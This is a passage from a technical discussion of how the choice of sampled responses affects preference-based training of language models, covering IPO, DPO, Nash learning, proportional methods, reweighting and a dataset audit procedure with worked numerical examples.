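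Suppose each of four responses beats the one k places below it with probability 0.5 + 0.1k. Each response then does better than the next by 0.1 against every opponent, so the sampler has no effect on IPO's rewards. From a uniform start with η = 2, the top response ends up with 33% of the probability if α = 0 and 86% if α = 0.9. If α = 1, it has 86% after ten rounds and 99% after 25. Since the sampler makes no difference here, updating the reference is enough to cause the collapse.

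Chen and colleagues argue that a larger on-policy share contributes to concentration. Their lower bound on the top response's probability for α below 1 has ηλ in the exponent, but the factor λ does not follow from the update rule, where η multiplies the effect of the whole mixture μ_t. The exponent also contains 1 − λ, so the bound is uninformative for entirely on-policy sampling. On-policy samples may speed up the collapse or slow it down, depending on where each response's advantage lies. Chen and colleagues also prove that a similar collapse occurs with DPO.

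### Simulations based on HelpSteer scores

To test these predictions, Chen and colleagues simulated the loop with preferences derived from HelpSteer, whose 35,331 responses have separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They kept prompts with at least four responses and chose four at random for each, which gave 7,497 sets. For each pair in a set, they picked one of the five qualities at random and applied the logistic function to the difference in scores to get the preference probability.

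They then applied the update formulas for 3,000 rounds, starting from a uniform policy. For the 118 matrices with a cycle, they measured how much each response's probability varied over time. For the 4,924 strongly transitive ones, they measured the entropy of the final policy, which is zero when one response has all the probability.

With IPO, oscillations on the cyclic matrices grew as α or ηλ increased, though their size varied widely between matrices. With DPO, η and λ mattered much more than α. On the strongly transitive matrices, raising α or η brought the final entropy close to zero. Raising only λ, the on-policy share, made the final policy slightly less concentrated on average under both methods, as measured by entropy.

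Further runs on two of the matrices used the result of five simulated comparisons in place of each probability. The same patterns appeared, but runs based on the same matrix could collapse at different times or oscillate with different periods. Each run kept the same simulated results throughout, while a real loop would collect new noisy labels each round.

A cycle can arise because the simulation judges one pair on correctness and the next on verbosity, like a single annotator who keeps changing criteria. The matrices therefore do not represent groups of people. If everyone in a population picked a quality at random, the population's probabilities would be averaged over all five qualities and would probably conflict less. The method also treats a higher score as better on every quality, so a more verbose response always wins on verbosity.

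The filtering removed 2,455 sets, about a third of the total, because their matrices had no cycle but were not strongly transitive. A different sampler could reverse at least one pair in each of these sets, so the experiments left out nearly all the sets in which a reversal was possible. With the cyclic sets included, 34% of the original 7,497 sets had such a pair. This figure does not estimate how common reversals are among real annotators, because it depends on choosing a random quality for each pair. It also does not show how many reversals would occur under the samplers developers use.

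### Responses that disappear from the samples

In the formulas, every response keeps some probability forever, but developers draw only a limited number of samples. In the ten-round example, the chance that a set of eight responses to the prompt contains C is 96% at the start, 28% after four rounds, and less than 2% after ten. Losing C does little harm, since everyone ranks it below B. But B, which 40% of annotators like best, also declines, and after 30 rounds fewer than 5% of such sets contain it.

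Once a response stops appearing, new comparisons provide no direct evidence about its reward, and a reward model that shares parameters across responses has to infer it from other responses. A response that became rare because of noisy labels, or because of the alternatives in an early round, may not recover. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes online preference optimisation as "constrained by what the learner actually produces" and says it mainly reshapes what a model already does.

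Even the Condorcet winner, A, can disappear when samples are small. When the starting policy gives C 90% of the time, A's probability stays below 10% for five rounds. In each of those rounds, a set of eight samples would more often than not contain no A. The argument that A must win assumes that A's score affects every update, which may not hold for a small sample.

On-policy sampling can also improve coverage by producing more of the good responses that the starting model rarely gave. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) studies how coverage changes during on-policy DPO. It proves that any method that samples only from the starting model needs a number of comparisons that grows as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error, and describes on-policy training's advantage over these methods as exponential. This advantage is in how quickly training reaches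 its target, which is a separate question from how the target depends on the sampler.

### Experiments with on-policy and fixed data

On-policy data often, but not always, gives better results in experiments on trained models. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO for two rounds. Each round used either on-policy responses or fixed responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. A separate model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs. The table shows how often each model's answers beat reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark, after a correction for length.

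| Data in rounds 1 and 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fixed, fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed, on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, fixed | 36.4% | about 22% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, on-policy | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 did best with on-policy data in both rounds, Zephyr with fixed data followed by on-policy data, and Phi-2 with fixed data in both rounds. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs diverse responses to learn which kinds are preferred, and later benefits more from high-quality ones. This could explain the result for Zephyr, whose own early samples may have been too poor or too similar for it to learn much from them.

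These results do not isolate the effect of the comparison set, because switching from fixed to on-policy data also changes the quality and variety of the responses and how closely they match what the model would write. Sun and colleagues also say they study only the diversity of responses, not disagreement between annotators. One model supplied every label, so the experiment contained no groups of annotators whose influence could change between rounds.

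Other recent comparisons have the same limitation. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) found that DPO on fixed pairs was weaker than online DPO for an image generator, and judged the images with five automatic metrics. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) includes iterative DPO as a strong baseline for a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, and evaluates every method with a single reward model that stands in for people's true preferences. These scores can rise while one group gains and another loses. To find out whether the shift from B to A happens in practice, researchers would have to ask several groups to judge each round's policy, then report each group's results separately.

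## Sampling designs and training methods that reduce the dependence

Several methods make the learned order of two responses depend less, or not at all, on what the sampler happened to draw. Each has drawbacks, which Arrow's theorem partly explains.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The theorem is about methods that turn people's rankings of three or more responses into one collective ranking. Maura-Rivero and colleagues state it with three conditions:

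- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two responses depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one response to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose ranking always becomes the collective ranking.

No deterministic method meets all three if it has to produce a ranking without cycles for every possible combination of individual rankings.

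Suppose a method orders each pair of responses using only the share of people who prefer one to the other, and treats all responses alike. In the earlier cycle, three equal groups rank the responses 1, 2, 3; 2, 3, 1; and 3, 1, 2, so 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each by two to one. Because the shares are equal, the method must give the same result for all three pairs, and only a tie avoids a cycle. With 100 responses and 100 equal groups arranged in the same way, each response beats the next by 99 to 1, and the last beats the first by the same margin, so the method must treat even a 99-to-1 preference as a tie.

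Sampler invariance is compatible with Arrow's theorem. A Borda score against a fixed list of opponents doesn't depend on what the model generates, but it violates Arrow's independence condition because it depends on how people rank the opponents. Developers who want the order of two responses to depend only on direct choices between them have to give up another property, such as a ranking without cycles.

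### Reweighting to a stated comparison distribution

Developers can choose a comparison distribution ρ, publish it, and correct the data to match it. They multiply the loss on each comparison of y with z by

ρ(y)ρ(z) / [μ(y)μ(z)].

This gives less weight to pairs that the sampler draws too often and more to pairs that it draws too rarely. With unlimited data, the fit is the same as if both responses had come from ρ. If developers did not draw the two responses independently, they can divide by the probability of the pair instead. Either way, every pair that ρ can produce must appear in the data. For example, if every comparison includes the same baseline response, there are no choices between two other responses to reweight.

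In the running example, 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Suppose the sampler draws A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time, and the developers choose a uniform ρ. Each comparison between A and B then gets a weight of 0.55, and each comparison with C gets 2.47. These weights lower A's reward from 1.49 to 1.24 and raise B's from 1.29 to 1.55, so B now scores higher than A.

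Unequal weights make the estimates noisier. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same precision. Here it is 62% of the number of comparisons between different responses, and it would be about 9% if C made up only 1% of the sample.

Those figures assume three kinds of answer with known frequencies. For whole texts, the weights quickly become useless because the probability of a text is a product of one factor for each token (a word or part of a word). If ρ and μ typically differ by about 10% on each token, and these differences are independent, the logarithm of the weight for a pair of 500-token responses has a variance of about 10. If that logarithm is roughly normal, the effective sample size is e^(−10) of the real one, so it takes about 22,000 comparisons to get an effective sample size of one. Capping the largest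 weights reduces the noise, but the result then depends partly on the sampler again.

A more practical approach is to sort responses into kinds of answer and weight them by how common each kind is. The uniqueness weights of Procaccia and colleagues work similarly, but use distance in an embedding space instead of explicit categories.

Choosing ρ is a value judgement. In the example, each minority member counts 1.22 times as much as a majority member in the comparison of A and B if ρ gives C a tenth of the probability, and twice as much if ρ is uniform. "Uniform" could mean uniform over wordings, distinct answers or points of view. The comparisons can't show which choice is right, but other people can see and dispute a published ρ, and it stays the same when developers change the model or its temperature.

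### Choosing what to sample

Designers can also choose a sampler to produce a particular ranking. Chen and colleagues prove that for any population with a Condorcet winner, some sampler makes IPO give that response the highest probability. More generally, some sampler makes IPO rank every member of the Smith set above all other responses. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it.

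This design draws strong responses often. If the sampler almost always draws A, the Borda scores in the example are close to 0.5 for A and 0.4 for both B and C. Chen and colleagues consider such samplers realistic because people and well-trained models tend to produce better responses more often than a uniform sampler would.

However, developers need to know the preferences to choose the sampler. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating them with dueling bandits, algorithms that choose each new comparison based on earlier results, but leave the details to future work. A naive version would mostly sample whichever response ranked first last time. In the example, this works from any starting point. Sampling mostly C puts B first, sampling mostly B puts A first, and sampling mostly A keeps A first. But the method can fail if A narrowly beats three other responses, which beat one another by large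 majorities in a cycle. Starting from any of those three, the developers would keep cycling through them and never sample mostly A.

Even a well-chosen sampler helps only with the top of the ranking. As described earlier, no full-support sampler reproduces the majority order for some populations. Drawing the best responses more often can also make the trained policy more concentrated.

Developers can instead aim for varied responses. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues showed that variety makes a preference measurable when the model's usual responses hardly differ on what some people care about.

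Choosing a varied set of candidates also sets the weight of each group. If developers show annotators one response of each kind, A, B and C, and collect all three comparisons equally often, the fit is the same as under uniform sampling, and B's reward is 0.31 higher than A's. If they dropped C because nobody likes it best, A would have the highest reward. Developers who choose the candidates are therefore also choosing the distribution ρ, and they should be explicit about that choice.

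### Majority labels

Another method is to ask several annotators about each pair and train only on the majority's choice. If these labels contain no cycle, a single ranking fits all of them. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every other response, so no full-support sampler can reverse their order. Without a penalty, the gaps between rewards would keep growing during training. A penalty that weights each response by its share of the sample prevents this and preserves the order.

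This holds for the true majority, but a small panel's majority often differs from it, so the panel's labels keep some of the dependence. The table shows the results for the example when different, randomly chosen annotators judge each pair.

| Annotators per pair | Chance that the label puts A above B | Share of C at which B overtakes A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 65% | 30% |
| 5 | 68% | 37% |
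| 9 | 73% | 47% |
| 25 | 85% | 69% |

With one annotator per pair, taking the majority changes nothing. Three or five annotators make reversals harder to produce but do not prevent them. Developers could instead train a model to predict the preference probabilities and round each prediction to 0 or 1, but rounding magnifies any error in a prediction near one half.

With enough annotators, a 60–40 split in favor of A produces the same majority label as a 100–0 split, so the 40% who prefer B have no effect on whether A ranks above B. This can lower average utility considerably. Suppose 60% of annotators value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. Average utility is 0.60 for A and 0.94 for B, but majority labels rank A first.

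Majority labels also make the problem worse when majority preferences form a cycle. For the three equal groups above, the order still depends on the sampler, and the differences between Borda scores triple because the labels turn each two-thirds majority into a certainty.

Gölz and colleagues pose as an open question whether the Copeland rule, which corresponds to training on majority labels, would make leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena less sensitive to the choice of pairs.

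### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A reward forces responses onto a single scale. Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by treating the preference probabilities as the payoffs of a game. Each of two players chooses a policy. The game draws one response from each policy and asks a random annotator to choose between them. Training looks for the policy with the best guaranteed win rate:

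max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the average of P(y ≻ z) with y drawn from π and z from π′. Because the players have the same options, neither can guarantee more than one half, and the best policy guarantees exactly that. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the solution is a maximal lottery, a distribution that no other distribution beats on average. As Halpern and colleagues recount, Germain Kreweras introduced the idea and Peter Fishburn developed it.

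In the example, the maximal lottery always gives A. Any policy that sometimes gives B or C loses to one that always gives A, because A beats each of them by 60 to 40. The sampler affects how precisely developers can estimate each preference probability, but the game does not weight pairs by how often the sampler drew them.

To train a model this way, Maura-Rivero and colleagues used self-play preference optimization. The current policy generates several responses, and each response's reward is its average win rate against the others. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of the responses that did well. This reward is a Borda score against the current policy, so early rounds can favour B, as in the on-policy loop described earlier. The algorithm returns a mixture of the policies from all rounds. The researchers filled 10% of each training batch with uniformly chosen colours so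 that every option would continue to be sampled.

#### The welfare guarantee

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning attains the best possible distortion, about β/2 when β is large, for any sampler that covers every pair. Let π_N be the Nash policy and π* the policy with the highest average utility within the same limit on drift. Since an opponent could have chosen π*, the Nash policy wins at least half the time against it. Averaging the linearisation lemma from the previous discussion of distortion over draws from the two policies gives

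0 ≤ P(π_N ≻ π*) − ½ ≤ β[LU(π_N) − ℓU(π*)].

Therefore

U(π*)/U(π_N) ≤ L/ℓ = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

The proof for reward-based training needs an extra term for the average utility of the sampled responses. This proof does not, because the policy competes directly against π*. The argument also holds for other limits on drift, as long as the set of allowed policies is closed and convex.

The guarantee applies to the earlier construction in which, at β = 10, the reward misranked a and b because the sampler almost always drew c. Nash learning compares a with b directly and picks a, which beats b 73% of the time.

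However, this assumes unlimited data. When c makes up 99.94% of the sample, only one comparison in several million is between a and b. Gölz and colleagues' error bound for finite data grows as the smallest sampling probability shrinks. Even a uniform sampler needs a lot of data when there are many responses. With 1,000 responses, collecting 100 judgements on each pair takes about 50 million comparisons.

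In practice, developers train a model that takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer. The model shares parameters across pairs, so it may fit common pairs better than rare ones. The sampler can then influence the result through its effect on the model's prediction errors, much as it does with a restricted reward.

#### The effect of the reference policy

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which both players pay. Halpern and colleagues note that the equilibrium remains unique. In terms of η, the best reply to an opponent multiplies the reference policy by exp(η times the win rate against that opponent). At equilibrium both players use the same policy, so

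π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(η Σ π(z) P(y ≻ z)).

If the on-policy IPO loop converges while the reference policy stays fixed, it also converges here. The table shows the result for the example with a uniform reference policy.

| η | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

At η = 2, B is slightly more probable than A even though A wins their direct comparison, because the penalty keeps C common enough to affect the result. The sampler that produced the training data still has no effect. But a reference policy that often gives C can make B more probable than A, so other responses still have some influence on a penalised Nash policy.

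#### Does it satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives?

Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that maximal lotteries satisfy the condition in a probabilistic sense, citing a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt about collective preferences between lotteries. Under this version of the condition, if two lotteries use only responses from some set, the collective preference between them depends only on how individuals compare lotteries over that set. Maximal lotteries satisfy it because the average margin between the two lotteries involves only pairs from the set. The method avoids Arrow's conclusion by allowing collective preferences to form a cycle.

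The probabilities that the lottery assigns may change when a response is removed. But removing a response that the lottery never selects is harmless, because the opponent could already play all the remaining distributions and none of them could beat the lottery. The experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this case, since the method hardly ever chose green when all three colours were present.

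Removing a member of a cycle has a different effect. Suppose 20% of people rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3; 40% in the order 2, 3, 1; and 40% in the order 3, 1, 2. Then response 1 beats 2 by 60 to 40, 2 beats 3 by 60 to 40, and 3 beats 1 by 80 to 20. In a three-way cycle, the lottery gives each response a probability in proportion to the winning margin between the other two, so responses 1, 2 and 3 get 20%, 60% and 20%. If response 3 is removed, response 1 still beats response 2 and gets all the probability.

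| Responses available | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 | Probability of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 1 and 2 | 100% | 0% | – |

Response 2 goes from being three times as likely as response 1 to having zero probability, although nobody has changed how they rank the two. The choice therefore violates independence when the menu changes. Sampler invariance still holds, because every full-support sampler produces the same lottery when all three responses are available.

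Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained models on a preference cycle but did not remove any of the options from it. Three simulated people ranked the colours so that red beat blue, blue beat green and green beat red, each by two to one. Models trained with self-play chose each colour about a third of the time. Those trained with standard RLHF chose green almost every time, even though the three colours had equal Borda scores and only chance could favour one.

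#### Near-duplicates and narrow majorities

Halpern and colleagues point out that exact copies do not affect maximal lotteries, but near-duplicates can, however similar they are. Suppose A and B are the only responses, and A beats B by 50.1 to 49.9. The lottery always selects A. If we add a slightly better wording of B that beats A by 50.1 to 49.9 and also narrowly beats the old wording, the lottery always selects the new wording instead of A.

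The switch happens because the lottery always selects a response that beats all others, however small its majorities. A minority of 49.9% can get nothing, as can the 40% in the running example. Penalising drift from the reference policy makes the switch more gradual, but it also makes the result depend on that policy, as described above.

### Giving each group a share

Kim and colleagues propose a method that aims to give each response a probability in line with the share of people who like it best. It needs only pairwise preference probabilities. For each response y, let u(y) be its lowest win rate against any other response. The people who like y best choose it in every comparison, so their share of the population cannot exceed u(y). The method sets

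π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(z).

In the running example, u is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, and the policy gives A 60% of the time, B 40% and C never. These rates match the first choices exactly and don't depend on the sampler.

Pairwise data do not always allow such a good match. If half the population ranks three responses a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a, every win rate is one half, so each response gets a third of the probability. But b is nobody's favourite, and each group's favourite should get half, so it gets only two thirds of its share. Kim and colleagues prove that, with M responses, no pairwise method can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, which is two thirds in this example. Their method guarantees each group at least 1/Σu(z) of its share, and developers can calculate this fraction from the preference probabilities.

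Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule, because always choosing the Condorcet winner gives no probability to any other favourite. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter κ (β in their notation) and multiply each probability by exp(κu(y)) before rescaling. At κ = 10, A's probability in the example rises from 60% to 92%. As κ grows, the method approaches always picking the Condorcet winner when one exists.

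The first test used 20 films and rankings from 1,297 people in the MovieLens dataset. Each trial used 100,000 sampled comparisons. The win rate in the table is against a film picked uniformly at random. The proportionality score is the smallest ratio of a film's probability to the share of people who rank it first.

| Method | Win rate | Proportionality score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
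| Nash learning | 0.771 | 0 |
| Proportional, κ = 0 | 0.599 | 0.487 |
| Proportional, very large κ | 0.778 | 0 |

They then fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters. On synthetic questions about favourite colours, κ = 0 had a win rate of 0.62 against the original model and a proportionality score of 0.09, while DPO had 0.86 and 0. On general instructions, with two types of simulated annotator who preferred different styles, κ = 0 had 0.84 and 0.50, while DPO had 0.85 and 0.38. GPT-4.1 classified the responses to these instructions, which added noise. None of these tests varied the sampler, so they support the claim about proportionality but do not test sampler invariance.

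The method is less prone to manipulation than Nash learning or standard RLHF. A group with share w cannot push its favourite above (w + 1)/2 by misreporting, so a group of 40% can push it to at most 70%. In the film test, the average gain from misreporting was 0.061 for standard RLHF, 0.012 for Nash learning and 0.0009 for the proportional method at κ = 1.

Near-duplicates are a bigger problem. If the running example contains two equally good wordings of A, each has a u of 0.5, because each is preferred to the other half the time, while B still has 0.4. Together the two wordings receive 71% of the probability, compared with 60% for the single wording. Ten wordings would receive 93%. Developers would have to merge paraphrases before applying the formula.

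Halpern and colleagues describe another approach that needs no group labels. It fits a small collection of rewards whose combined choices reproduce the observed preference probabilities. In the example, a reward with 60% weight ranks the responses A, B, C, and one with 40% weight ranks them B, C, A. Together they match the probabilities for all three pairs, so the fit doesn't depend on how often each pair appears. However, different collections can match the same probabilities and may imply different groups. Halpern and colleagues report that, under suitable assumptions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the distribution of types.

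### Different policies for different groups

If developers know which group a user belongs to, they can give each group a different answer. In the example, they could give A to the majority and B to the minority. Suppose the majority values A at 1 and B at 0.2, and the minority values A at 0 and B at 1. Average utility would then be 1.00, compared with 0.60 if everyone received A and 0.52 if everyone received B. Members of each group agree with one another, so the sampler could not reverse either group's order, and an ordinary reward fitted to each group separately would be enough.

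This becomes harder when groups overlap. A user may be a teacher, a parent and a Spanish speaker at once, but can receive only one response. Training a separate policy for every combination of ten groups could require up to 1,024 policies, most of them with very little data. Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, developed by Brodkey and colleagues, avoids this by keeping a distribution over responses for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the distributions for that user's groups, collects one comparison, and uses the result to update them.

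The result extends the Nash guarantee to every group at once. For each group, no fixed policy within the drift limit beats what the group's members receive by more than a small margin on average. By the same lemma, the distortion within each group approaches the β/2 bound as the amount of data grows. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite that the limit allows, their distortion approaches 1. If group membership provides no information about preferences, the worst case is no better than for a single policy.

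The choice of pairs affects how much data this takes. With m responses, sampling pairs uniformly requires a number of comparisons that grows with m(m − 1)/2. Drawing one response from the current policy and the other uniformly from the rest reduces this factor to m − 1, which for 100 responses is 99 instead of 4,950. Both designs give the same type of guarantee, so here developers can adapt their sampling to use fewer labels without changing the training goal. The error for each group depends on how many of its members take part, so small groups still need enough annotators.

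Brodkey and colleagues also ran an exploratory study in which language models, in place of people, rated six answers to one question. Their method lowered distortion in every group they evaluated. Both this study and the coffee study described earlier used a short, fixed list of options, and it is unclear how well the method would work with a language model's open-ended responses.

The approach requires the same group information during training and use, and someone has to decide in advance which groups to distinguish. Halpern and colleagues also mention the concern that personalisation in general may narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold. Some decisions also have to be the same for everyone, such as a company's policy on which requests its model should refuse.

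### Auditing a dataset

Developers who keep the standard method can at least find out whether the sampler decides the order of responses they care about. An audit for one prompt could go as follows:

1. Generate a few hundred responses with the sampler that produced the training data, and sort them into perhaps three to eight distinct answers. Merge paraphrases, and record each answer's share of the sample.
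2. Collect several hundred judgements on every pair of answers. Assign annotators to pairs at random, show the two answers in random order, and record which annotator made each judgement.
3. Estimate P(y ≻ z) for every pair and calculate each answer's Borda score from the recorded shares.
4. For each pair, with y ranked above y′, calculate D(z) = P(y ≻ z) − P(y′ ≻ z) for every answer z. If none is negative, changing the shares of these answers cannot reverse the order.
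5. For each z with a negative D(z), report the share at which the order flips, d/(d + e). Here e is the size of the negative value, and d is the average of D over the other answers in their current proportions.
6. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the judgements to find the margin of error.

For the running example with C at a tenth of the sample, the true results would be:

| Order | Answer that could reverse it | Current share | Share at which the order flips |
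|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | C | 10% | 20% |
| A over C | None | – | Never |
| B over C | None | – | Never |

The flip point is hard to measure precisely. With 400 judgements per pair, the 95% margin of error on the 20% figure is about 8 percentage points, so the developers could say that the order is probably safe now but might reverse if C became somewhat more common. With 100 judgements per pair, the margin is about 16 points, which is too wide to show that the order is safe at C's current share. Comparing every pair at 400 judgements each takes 1,200 judgements for three answers and 11,200 for eight.

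A small negative estimate of D(A) can be due to sampling error. B and C do equally well against A, so the true D(A) for that pair is 0, but with 400 judgements an estimate of −0.03 would not be unusual. That estimate would imply that B and C swap places once A makes up about 94% of the sample. A flip point that close to 100%, with a margin of error that includes the possibility that they never swap, is no evidence of a real reversal.

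The audit describes a fit in which each answer has its own reward. To also check the trained reward model, developers can compare its ranking of the same answers with the Borda order from step 3. If they recorded the annotators' groups, they can repeat steps 3 to 5 for each group to see whose preferences a change in the sampler would favour.
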